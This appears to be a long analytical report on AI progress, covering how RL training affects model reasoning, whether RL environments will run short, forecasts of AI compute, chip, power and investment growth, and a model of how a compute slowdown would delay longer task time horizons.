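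Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the original models rarely solved, RL raised the larger model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one coding benchmark.

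They also compared the methods that the larger model used before and after RL. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the later answers used a method absent from the original model's answers to the same question. Those methods may not have been new to the model, because the comparison included only 16 original answers to each question. A method that the model used once in 100 attempts would usually have been missing. In their mathematical model, RL can raise pass@*k* just by making rare, valid strategies more common, so a higher pass@*k* doesn't establish that RL created new abilities.

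Shen and colleagues could look more closely because they studied chess, where a program can check every move. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models, and extra pretraining often raised it more than extra RL did.

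I think this dispute matters less for the next few years than it seems. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 10% chance of solving it in 1,024, so most tests would count the problem as unsolvable for the model. If RL raised the success rate to one in two, someone who cannot check thousands of attempts would regard that as a new ability. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. As 80,000 Hours points out, raising an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing 20 steps from about 10% to about 80%. RL could therefore lengthen time horizons a great deal without adding anything that the original model could never do.

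The dispute matters more for when RL's gains will end. If RL only makes models more reliable, its gains must run out once most steps in a task are nearly certain to succeed, and further progress has to come from pretraining or something new. None of these experiments shows how close frontier models are to that point. Cheng and colleagues ran RL for only 200 training steps, compared with more than 7,000 in the largest runs by Khatri and colleagues.

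### Will developers run out of tasks?

More RL compute is useful only if the model has something to learn from. In the most common current method, the model attempts a problem several times, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time almost always produces a mix of successes and failures. A problem that it solves 99% of the time produces a mix in about 15% of cases, and one that it solves once in 1,000 attempts produces a mix in less than 2%.

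As a model improves, it uses up its training tasks. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling because compute no longer went to problems from which the model could learn little. Developers have to keep adding harder problems, each with a way of checking the answer. For agents, they also have to build the environment, such as a working copy of a company's software.

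Reinforcement learning (RL) takes more compute as tasks get longer. If the average attempt becomes ten times longer, the same compute allows a tenth as many attempts, and each still ends in a single success or failure unless somebody designs intermediate rewards. Ord estimates that RL already gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does. That ratio should fall further as time horizons grow from hours to months.

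Todd is more optimistic. A stronger model can solve harder problems, and its correct solutions become training data for the next model. AI can also grade answers that have no simple check, such as business strategies, because judging them is easier than devising them. These methods largely solve the shortage of worked solutions, but they help less with the shortage of problems. If the grader rewards the wrong behavior, the model will learn that behavior.

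Developers would need environments for only a few subjects if training in one, such as mathematics, made models better at everything. Cheng and colleagues found no such general benefit. On many other tasks, the same mathematics training improved one of their two models and made the other worse. But when Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, scores improved on about 90% of benchmarks, and on most by more than five percentage points. Those benchmarks consist largely of questions with clear answers, so they probably overstate how well the gains carry over to office work. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing from its first reasoning model.

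The evidence from 2026 is mostly about demand. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and others, now works mainly on RL. This fits the credit Todd gives to better environments, and developers evidently still find new ones worth buying or building. But demand would look strong whether the supply of environments was plentiful or tightening, so we can't tell how close a shortage is without figures for prices and output. I expect shortages to appear first in long, messy work, where reliable checks are hardest to build, while models continue to improve at mathematics and coding.

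### How much of the faster pace is due to RL?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and compared how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three: Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics scores. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models described the data most accurately overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

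The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for these problems and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed RL at this kind of problem, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. RL could explain the pattern, since the three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. But developers also began to let models think for longer around the same time, so the trends alone cannot separate the two causes.

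OpenAI's models offer a cleaner comparison. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. If so, 18 months of gains came from RL and other training after pretraining, not from larger base models. Epoch AI thought it quite possible that o3 used a newer base, GPT-4.1, which would weaken the comparison.

Longer thinking clearly explains much of the gain from reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models improved as much on some mathematics and science benchmarks as they would have with roughly ten times more pretraining compute, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. It compared two of Anthropic's Claude models, with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Ord used Epoch AI's data on the same models and attributed most of the gain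 to longer thinking.

Ord and Epoch AI got different results because Ord compared the models at equal answer lengths, while Epoch AI compared them with extended thinking switched off. Even then, the newer model wrote answers two to three times as long, so some of the gain Epoch AI credited to training came from longer thinking. I think Ord's comparison better isolates what training did at a fixed length. But RL taught models to use long chains of thought productively, so without it, much of the benefit of longer thinking would have been lost too.

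The time horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four, so the speed-up accounts for roughly 43% of the current pace. If RL caused half of the speed-up, it contributes about 21% of the current pace, and losing that contribution would lengthen the doubling time to about five months. If RL caused all of it, losing RL's contribution would return the doubling time to about seven months. Epoch AI found that the trend became two to three times as fast, which implies a larger RL contribution. It would be 25% of the current pace if the trend doubled in speed and RL caused half of the increase, and 67% if the trend tripled in speed and RL caused all of it.

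The higher figures probably overstate RL's contribution, because developers would have spent more on pretraining if RL had not worked. Some of the gains also came from better software for agents, which they need to have memory and run programs. METR's tasks depend on this software much more than AIME does. It seems reasonable to attribute between a fifth and a half of the current pace in programming and mathematics to RL, and less in other work.

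Progress in 2026 is a partial test of whether growth in RL compute was the main cause of the faster progress. If You and Todd are right, that growth fell during 2025 or 2026 from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year. Progress should then have slowed if RL compute was the main cause, but Epoch AI's capabilities index stayed close to its post-2024 trend through September 2026. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI had saturated it by September. METR's time horizon can't show whether the pace changed, because its original tasks are now too easy for the best models.

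The effect of slower compute growth may be delayed, since developers need time to turn compute into released models. Or better environments and more efficient RL methods may have made up for the slower growth. Larger base models probably helped too. Todd reports that Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of trend on a combination of benchmarks, and that the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI has also fixed the problems that held back its pretraining.

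Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, had predicted something like this, saying in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Developers had little reason to pay for bigger base models while RL offered large gains for little money, but they had more reason once RL became expensive. Experiments by Khatri, Shen and their colleagues suggest that a bigger base model then makes RL more productive again. The end of very fast growth in RL compute may therefore cause little visible slowdown if developers have enough new compute to scale up both pretraining and RL.

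## When will growth in AI compute and investment slow?

Any further scaling of RL now depends on growth in AI compute, which will probably slow gradually from about 2028, though the date depends on which compute is measured. The largest training run is the compute that one laboratory uses to train a single model. A laboratory's research compute also includes its experiments, and total AI compute covers all the AI chips in the world, including those that serve customers. A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world total if the laboratory takes a larger share of new chips, and its largest training run can grow faster still if it uses a larger share of the laboratory's chips.

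### Nesov's arithmetic

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov compared the systems that developers used, or would soon be able to use, for their largest training runs. The last two rows are his projections.

| Year | System | Speed, in FLOP per second | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | About 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
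| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projected | Not given | $770 billion |

Computing speed rose about 160-fold in the four years to 2026, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. The cost of a system grew by a factor of 2.35 a year between 2024 and 2026. Most of the remaining growth came from an increase in the computing power that a dollar buys, which grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Nesov thought a $140 billion system in 2028 was just about plausible, but he doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI had become far more capable by then.

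If developers stop increasing their spending, the same money will still buy 1.4 times as much computing power each year. A tenfold increase would then take 6.8 years, compared with 1.8 years when computing power grows 3.55 times a year. That faster rate multiplies computing power about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4 times a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take a little over 22 years, until about 2050.

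A commenter called this too pessimistic and based an estimate on the supply of chips instead of the supply of money. Chip production could keep growing 1.3 times a year and chips could improve 1.2 times a year, for combined growth of about 1.55 times a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years, until 2045. Nesov accepted that date for a different reason. He allowed for the largest system of 2050 to cost $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure, which brings the date forward by about five years. But he expected a crash in the early 2030s and a later recovery rather than steady growth.

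They also discussed how weaker demand would affect chipmakers' profit margins. Nesov calculated that removing nearly all of Nvidia's margin would make a training system about 60% cheaper. This reduction could happen only once and would be equivalent to less than three years of growth at 1.4 times a year.

The 22-year estimate depends heavily on the assumption that spending growth falls to zero. If spending on the largest system grew 25% a year after 2028, compute would grow 1.75 times a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would take under 14 years. Nesov's calculation is therefore better evidence that compute growth must slow than that it will slow to 1.4 times a year.

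### How long new capacity takes to build

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow even if investors had the money, because larger projects take longer. It estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using it, at different levels of investment.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
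| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These are rough averages. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI put the lead time for Meta's Hyperion cluster at four to five years.

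On these figures, each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI expected investors to increase spending in steps, waiting each time to see whether the last step had paid off, so the delays would accumulate. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with Epoch AI's lead times it would not have one until about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be only half as strong.

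Epoch AI expected growth to slow "soon", but so far it hasn't. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by electricity use, and would end the year with more than 5. He estimated that Anthropic would grow from slightly less than 2 gigawatts to more than 5.

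Companies have committed to new spending before their earlier investments have paid off. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as reporting $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases and similar obligations that have not yet started. Meta has agreed to lease new data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029. These agreements make an abrupt stop in 2028 less likely, but they don't show how fast total capacity will grow.

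Lead times still limit how much companies can respond if demand exceeds their plans. A chip factory approved in early 2027 would start adding to supply in 2031 or 2032. Until then, extra chips for AI have to come from factories that companies have already built or begun, or be diverted from phones and other products.

### How many chips can the industry make?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel estimated how much AI computing capacity the world would add each year (first row of the table). He agreed that total capacity would exceed 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which implies at least 50 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

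| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity added, in gigawatts | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90–100 |
| Total at the end of the year, in gigawatts | 80 | 130 | 200 | About 295 |
| Growth in total computing power | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |

Because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, the last row assumes that the 50 gigawatts of older chips do as much work as 20 gigawatts of new ones, and that computing per watt rises by a factor of 1.4 each year. The slowdown is also gradual if that factor is 1.6, with growth of about 2.6 times in 2027 and 2.3 times in 2029.

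These are one analyst's spoken estimates, and he described 80 gigawatts in 2028 as the most he could imagine. He expects the yearly additions to grow more slowly because of the physical limits on supply.

The first constraint is factory space. Todd writes for 80,000 Hours that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips, and that until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. This allowed AI chip production to grow much faster than total chip production. AI chips now take about half of the most advanced capacity, so their share can only double once more. For example, if AI's use of that capacity doubled each year while the capacity itself grew 25% a year, AI would use all of it by spring 2028. After that, AI chip production could grow only as fast as TSMC expands.

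TSMC's expansion depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Todd thinks ASML might supply only enough of them for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, the compute available to train AI would grow by about 50% a year, whereas recently it has multiplied by three to five each year. The reply to Nesov gives a similar figure of 1.55 times a year, although the commenter expected production to grow faster and chips to improve more slowly.

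Growth in total installed compute would take several years to slow that much. If yearly production of computing power grew by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56) from 2029, the total in the table would grow by about 83% in 2029, 71% in 2030 and 65% in 2031. Most of the world's AI compute is only a year or two old, so each year's new chips add a lot to the existing total. Growth would therefore approach Todd's 50% gradually in the 2030s rather than drop to it in 2029.

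Todd cites Dylan Patel for the ASML limit, so the two estimates are not independent. In August, Dylan Patel expected ASML to make about 100 of its most advanced machines a year by 2030. Earlier in the year, Carl Zeiss, which makes the machines' mirrors, had not planned for that many. The cost of expanding is not the main obstacle. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that about $6 billion of spending on factories would add enough capacity to produce chips for another gigawatt every year. Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 billion a year per gigawatt, according to Dylan Patel. Yet he did not expect the suppliers to expand much more in the next three years, because news of demand takes a long time to reach companies so far up the supply chain and because capital is scarce.

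Memory chips are another limit. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) of the most advanced processors and 170,000 of memory, according to figures Dylan Patel gave in an earlier interview. At that rate, adding 70 gigawatts in 2028 would take nearly 12 million memory wafers, compared with about 5 million for this year's 30 gigawatts. Patel also reported that memory makers were raising prices very quickly while TSMC was raising them slowly. This is consistent with memory currently being scarcer than processors, although TSMC may be choosing not to charge more. The memory shortage has already begun, so it could slow growth before 2028.

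Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if chip sales stay at their current level, and that another tenfold increase would take 40% or more. Since electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, companies could pay two or three times as much for it. But they would still need new power plants, and large American plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

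The growth Dylan Patel forecasts would need far more power than Todd's 4%. He estimates that 70% of new AI capacity goes to the United States. If that continues, the US would have to supply about 105 of the 150 gigawatts he expects companies to add from 2026 through 2028. The research institute RAND projected that the US would add almost 160 gigawatts of theoretical generating capacity between 2024 and 2028, but power plants cannot all run at full output all the time. AI would need most of the new supply, or companies would have to build their own plants. Dylan Patel also mentioned moves in New York, Texas and Ohio to ban, pause or charge more for new data centres.

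Limits on factory space, lithography and power all suggest that total AI compute will grow more slowly between 2028 and 2030. The lithography limit will probably last longest, because the machines, their mirrors and the factories that use them all take years to build. A war over Taiwan could slow growth much earlier and more sharply than any of these limits.

### Will companies keep increasing their spending?

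Fitzgerald adds up capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, most of which goes on data centres and the chips inside them. At the end of October 2026, the four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion that year. That is almost three times what they spent in 2024, so spending grew about 1.7 times a year. Microsoft had lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

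Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald guesses that the four companies will spend about $1 trillion in total. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the largest data-centre companies. These figures imply growth of about 40–60% in 2027, slower than in the past two years. But it's too early to call this a slowdown, because the four companies raised their 2026 spending plans by roughly $90 billion from the $640 billion or so they planned in January. A similar revision in 2027 could bring growth back to its recent rate.

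Dylan Patel and Dwarkesh Patel estimate that AI hardware costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, before buildings and power plants. At that price, the 50 gigawatts Dylan Patel forecasts for 2027 would cost $2–2.5 trillion. The $1.163 trillion from the four largest spenders would cover about half, and the rest would have to come from companies such as SpaceX, smaller cloud companies and other countries. The 70 gigawatts he forecasts for 2028 would cost about $3 trillion at the same price.

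The companies can no longer pay for this growth out of their profits. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that it was minus $9.07 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. That was worse than the previous quarter, Alphabet's first negative quarter in 22 years as a public company. Bank of America expects a combined shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027. Four of these companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24.

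Lenders and shareholders can slow the build-out even if the companies want to continue. Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount after its October results, losing nearly $500 billion in value (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*). Existing orders will probably keep spending high through 2027. A funding slowdown could begin in 2028, when the sums needed become much larger, unless AI revenue grows enough to pay for the next round of spending.

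### Can the laboratories pay for it?

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because the company had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose 3.8 times, to $8.95 billion. As a share of revenue, this spending fell from 201% to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

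This growth may not last. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again. The Indian Express also cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade. Some of these are conditional, so the final bill may be lower. Spread evenly, the full amount would be about $80 billion a year, 4.5 times Anthropic's rate of compute spending in early 2026. If its spending keeps growing as fast as it did over the past year, it will reach that level in just over a year. The agreements therefore commit Anthropic to operating at a much larger scale, but not to several more years of growth at today's pace.

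OpenAI's figures come from leaks and private presentations. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to the Financial Times. In February, it had given investors a target of about $600 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) warns that the two figures may not cover the same things. *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026) relays a later report, based on unnamed sources, about this year and next.

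| OpenAI, all figures unconfirmed | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | About $36 billion | $105 billion | $350 billion |
| Cash burn (spending beyond revenue) | $45 billion | $40 billion | Not reported |

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027, then grow only about 1.5 times a year until 2030. Its compute spending probably follows a similar path. Adding its projected revenue and cash burn gives total spending of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. If three-quarters of that goes to computing, about $690 billion of the $856 billion for computing from 2026 to 2030 is left for the last three years, enough for growth of about 40% a year. If only half does, the growth is about 75% a year. Both rates are below the 80% spending growth in 2027, so OpenAI's projections, if accurate, suggest that its spending growth will slow from 2028.

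These projections also help test whether companies could afford the systems Nesov described. Dylan Patel put the price of renting a gigawatt at $10–15 billion a year, roughly a quarter to a third of what the hardware costs. At that ratio, a $140 billion system in 2028 would cost about $35–45 billion a year. OpenAI plans to spend an average of $171 billion a year, so the 2028 system now looks affordable. A $770 billion system in 2030 would cost about $190–250 billion a year, which is more than that average, so Nesov's doubt about 2030 still looks reasonable.

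Faster revenue growth could change this. Todd estimates that the leading AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, and that their revenue was growing 5.5-fold a year in 2026. At that rate they would earn about $3 trillion a year by late 2028, enough to pay for all of Dylan Patel's 70 gigawatts. At threefold growth they would earn about $900 billion and would still need investors for most of the money. OpenAI's projection of $350 billion for 2030 is far below either path, though companies may give investors cautious forecasts. Revenue will also depend on how useful the next models are, and so partly on whether RL keeps working.

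### Laboratories and training runs can slow at different times

OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the world total because they are taking a growing share of new capacity. Dylan Patel puts their combined share at about 30% in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. If they have 11 gigawatts between them at the end of 2026, taking 45% of the capacity added in 2027 would triple that to about 33. If their share then levelled off at half, their capacity would double in 2028 and grow 1.7-fold in 2029. Even if they took three-quarters of all new capacity in 2028, theirs would grow 2.6-fold, more slowly than in 2027. Patel thought so large a share would be hard to get, because they would have to pay two to four times today's prices. Better chips would add to all of these growth rates.

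Growth in the laboratories' compute should therefore slow more sharply than growth in total AI compute, probably in 2028. They could briefly protect research by serving fewer customers. According to Dylan Patel, a typical laboratory uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the models it releases and 40% for running models for customers. Cutting the last share to 20% would give it a third more compute for research and development. That would make up for only a few months of growth, and the laboratory would lose revenue it needs to buy more chips.

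The largest training run has much more room to grow. Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's pretraining of Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, while the company had multiple gigawatts in total. If the chips were about as efficient as those at Abilene, the run used at most about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be 20 times GPT-4's training compute, but only a tenth of what Nesov calculated for a run of three and a half months on the whole Abilene system. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for the run and may have used different chips, so the true amount could differ by a factor of two or more.

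A laboratory that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run could make that run ten times bigger without buying more chips. At Nesov's growth rate of 3.55 times a year, the largest run could keep growing for almost two years after the laboratory's total compute stopped growing. Since laboratories' total compute will keep growing too, they could probably keep enlarging their largest runs at the same pace until 2030 or slightly later.

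Laboratories may choose not to do larger training runs. Dylan Patel said that coordinating a run across several sites is difficult, and that giving a model more attempts at each task during RL does not always make it better. A larger run would also leave fewer chips for experiments. In 2025, Epoch AI expected laboratories to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for only one or two more years, by giving training a larger share of their chips. If Patel's figure for Mythos is right, Anthropic still had most of its room to increase that share in early 2026.

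## How much does AI progress slow when compute growth slows?

If the growth rate of AI compute fell by half, the growth rate of the time horizon would probably fall by 20% to 50%, and part of that slowdown would come after a delay. The range is wide because nobody knows how much algorithmic progress depends on having more compute. The 50% figure comes from a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which assumes that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute growth.

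### From compute to time horizon

The model starts with two equations. The first is

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

*Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, so *AC* is effective compute. *F* converts effective compute into a time horizon, and at this stage it can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes research:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

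*E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. The exponent *λ* sets how much faster algorithms improve when researchers have more experimental compute. If *λ* is 1, doubling that compute doubles the rate of improvement. The exponent *β* sets how much harder further improvements are to find as algorithms get better.

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If experimental compute grows at a steady exponential rate, algorithmic progress slows whenever *A*^*β* grows faster than *E*^*λ* and speeds up whenever it grows more slowly. The growth rate of *A* therefore settles at *λ*/*β* times that of experimental compute. In this model, algorithms keep improving exponentially only because experimental compute keeps growing exponentially.

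Combining the equations gives

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + *λ*/*β* × growth of *E*),

where *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a laboratory's research and development compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate. The growth of the time horizon is then *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) times the growth of that compute. (These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold yearly growth leaves twofold growth.)

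Whitfill and colleagues note that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute, which they reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, also grew at a roughly constant rate. If both rates were constant, *γ* must have been constant too, which makes *F* a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon, which would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

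They estimate that *γ* is about 0.45. At that value, ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer, and doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

The claim that compute caused the progress comes from the assumed equations, because the two trends can't establish it. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a constant ratio, and laboratories' staff, budgets and data were all growing during the same years.

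### What the experiment tested

If *F* is a power law, plotting log time horizon against log training compute should give a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size and compute, but their training methods are nearly the same.

They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other time horizons from the models' scores on standard benchmarks. This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted one slope to all of them, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels (*R*² = 0.906).

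The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which left the large ones with too little data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the *R*² rose to 0.949, but some flattening remained. They call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The experiment supports only the first equation. It can't show whether algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute slows, because it holds algorithms fixed. Both families also date from 2024, before most developers had adopted large-scale reasoning training, so they provide little evidence about how compute used for RL affects the time horizon.

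### A delay of four years, or seven

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue after 2030, and that computing power per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018.

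Under these assumptions, AI reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. The delay is seven years for one-month tasks at an 80% success rate, but only two years for one-week tasks at 50%.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For example, suppose the time horizon's growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, so that each year's worth of progress takes three years. A milestone due at the start of 2029 then arrives two years late, and one due at the start of 2030 arrives four years late. Models reach a given task length at 80% success later than at 50%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more.

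This matters for AGI because many jobs require more than 80% reliability. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are damaging or hard to detect. Models will reach 98% reliability later than 80%, so a compute slowdown would delay it even more.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues treat the flattening at the top of their graph as real and let *γ* fall as compute grows. AI then reaches 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two. If *γ* rises with compute, the delays are shorter than in the main forecast.

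### The forecast under the faster trend

Progress since then has been faster than the paper's baseline. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR researcher estimates that models will complete one-month tasks at 50% success by the end of 2029 if the long-run trend continues, or by the end of 2027 if the trend since 2024 does. Requiring 80% success adds about a year to the 2029 date and a few months to the 2027 date. If the faster trend holds, models will reach one-month tasks at 50% success before compute growth slows, so the four-year delay would disappear, though the slowdown would still delay longer tasks.

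Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, OpenAI's compute is growing about 4.2-fold a year and Anthropic's about 5.6-fold.

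Up to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. If that relationship still held, today's compute growth would double the time horizon every 4.8 to 5.8 months. It actually doubles about every four months, so faster compute growth accounts for between a quarter and three-fifths of the acceleration. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's compute figures include the computers that serve customers.

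The rest of the acceleration must come from something the model leaves out or treats as constant. RL is an obvious candidate. Whitfill and colleagues' model has no separate term for it, so its effects could enter through *A*, *γ* or both. The table shows how slower compute growth would change the time horizon's doubling time, first using the 2018–2025 relationship and then scaling from today's doubling time of four months.

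| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time on the 2018–2025 relationship | Doubling time scaled from today's pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 times (OpenAI's recent growth) | 6 months | 4 months |
| 2–2.5 times (implied by OpenAI's projections for 2028–2030) | 9–12 months | 6–8 months |
| 1.5 times (Todd's estimate if chip factories limit growth) | 21 months | 14 months |
| 1.4 times (no growth in spending, as in *Slowdown After 2028*) | 25 months | 17 months |

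If RL has produced only a temporary burst of algorithmic progress, the middle column is the better guide to what happens after the burst ends. The right-hand column is better if RL has permanently increased how much the time horizon gains from more compute. Even in the middle column, progress would be only moderately slower than before 2024 if compute grew as OpenAI's projections imply. Doubling times become much longer only if compute growth slows to about 1.5 times a year, a rate that the world's total AI compute probably wouldn't approach until the 2030s.

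### How far do algorithms depend on compute?

The main model leaves out research labour. This simplifies the mathematics, but it also means that better AI can't speed up AI research in the model, because AI systems that do research count as labour. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts apply only until such a self-sustaining software acceleration begins, if it ever does.

An appendix adds human researchers to the second equation, using an estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

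That staff figure may be too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that frontier laboratories' headcounts grew two- to threefold a year. The table applies the same formula to those rates and to two cases in which algorithmic progress doesn't slow. The last three rows assume that compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year.

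| Algorithmic progress when compute growth halves | Fall in the growth of the time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Depends on compute alone | 50% |
| Depends on compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | About 45% |
| Depends on compute and staff, with staff growing two- to threefold a year | 36–40% |
| Continues at threefold a year regardless | 28% |
| Continues at tenfold a year regardless | 19% |

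The appendix also assumes that adding researchers can partly make up for scarce compute. If researchers can't test their ideas without compute, hiring more of them won't help much, and the true figure is closer to 50%. Whitfill co-wrote an earlier study that tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as inconclusive.

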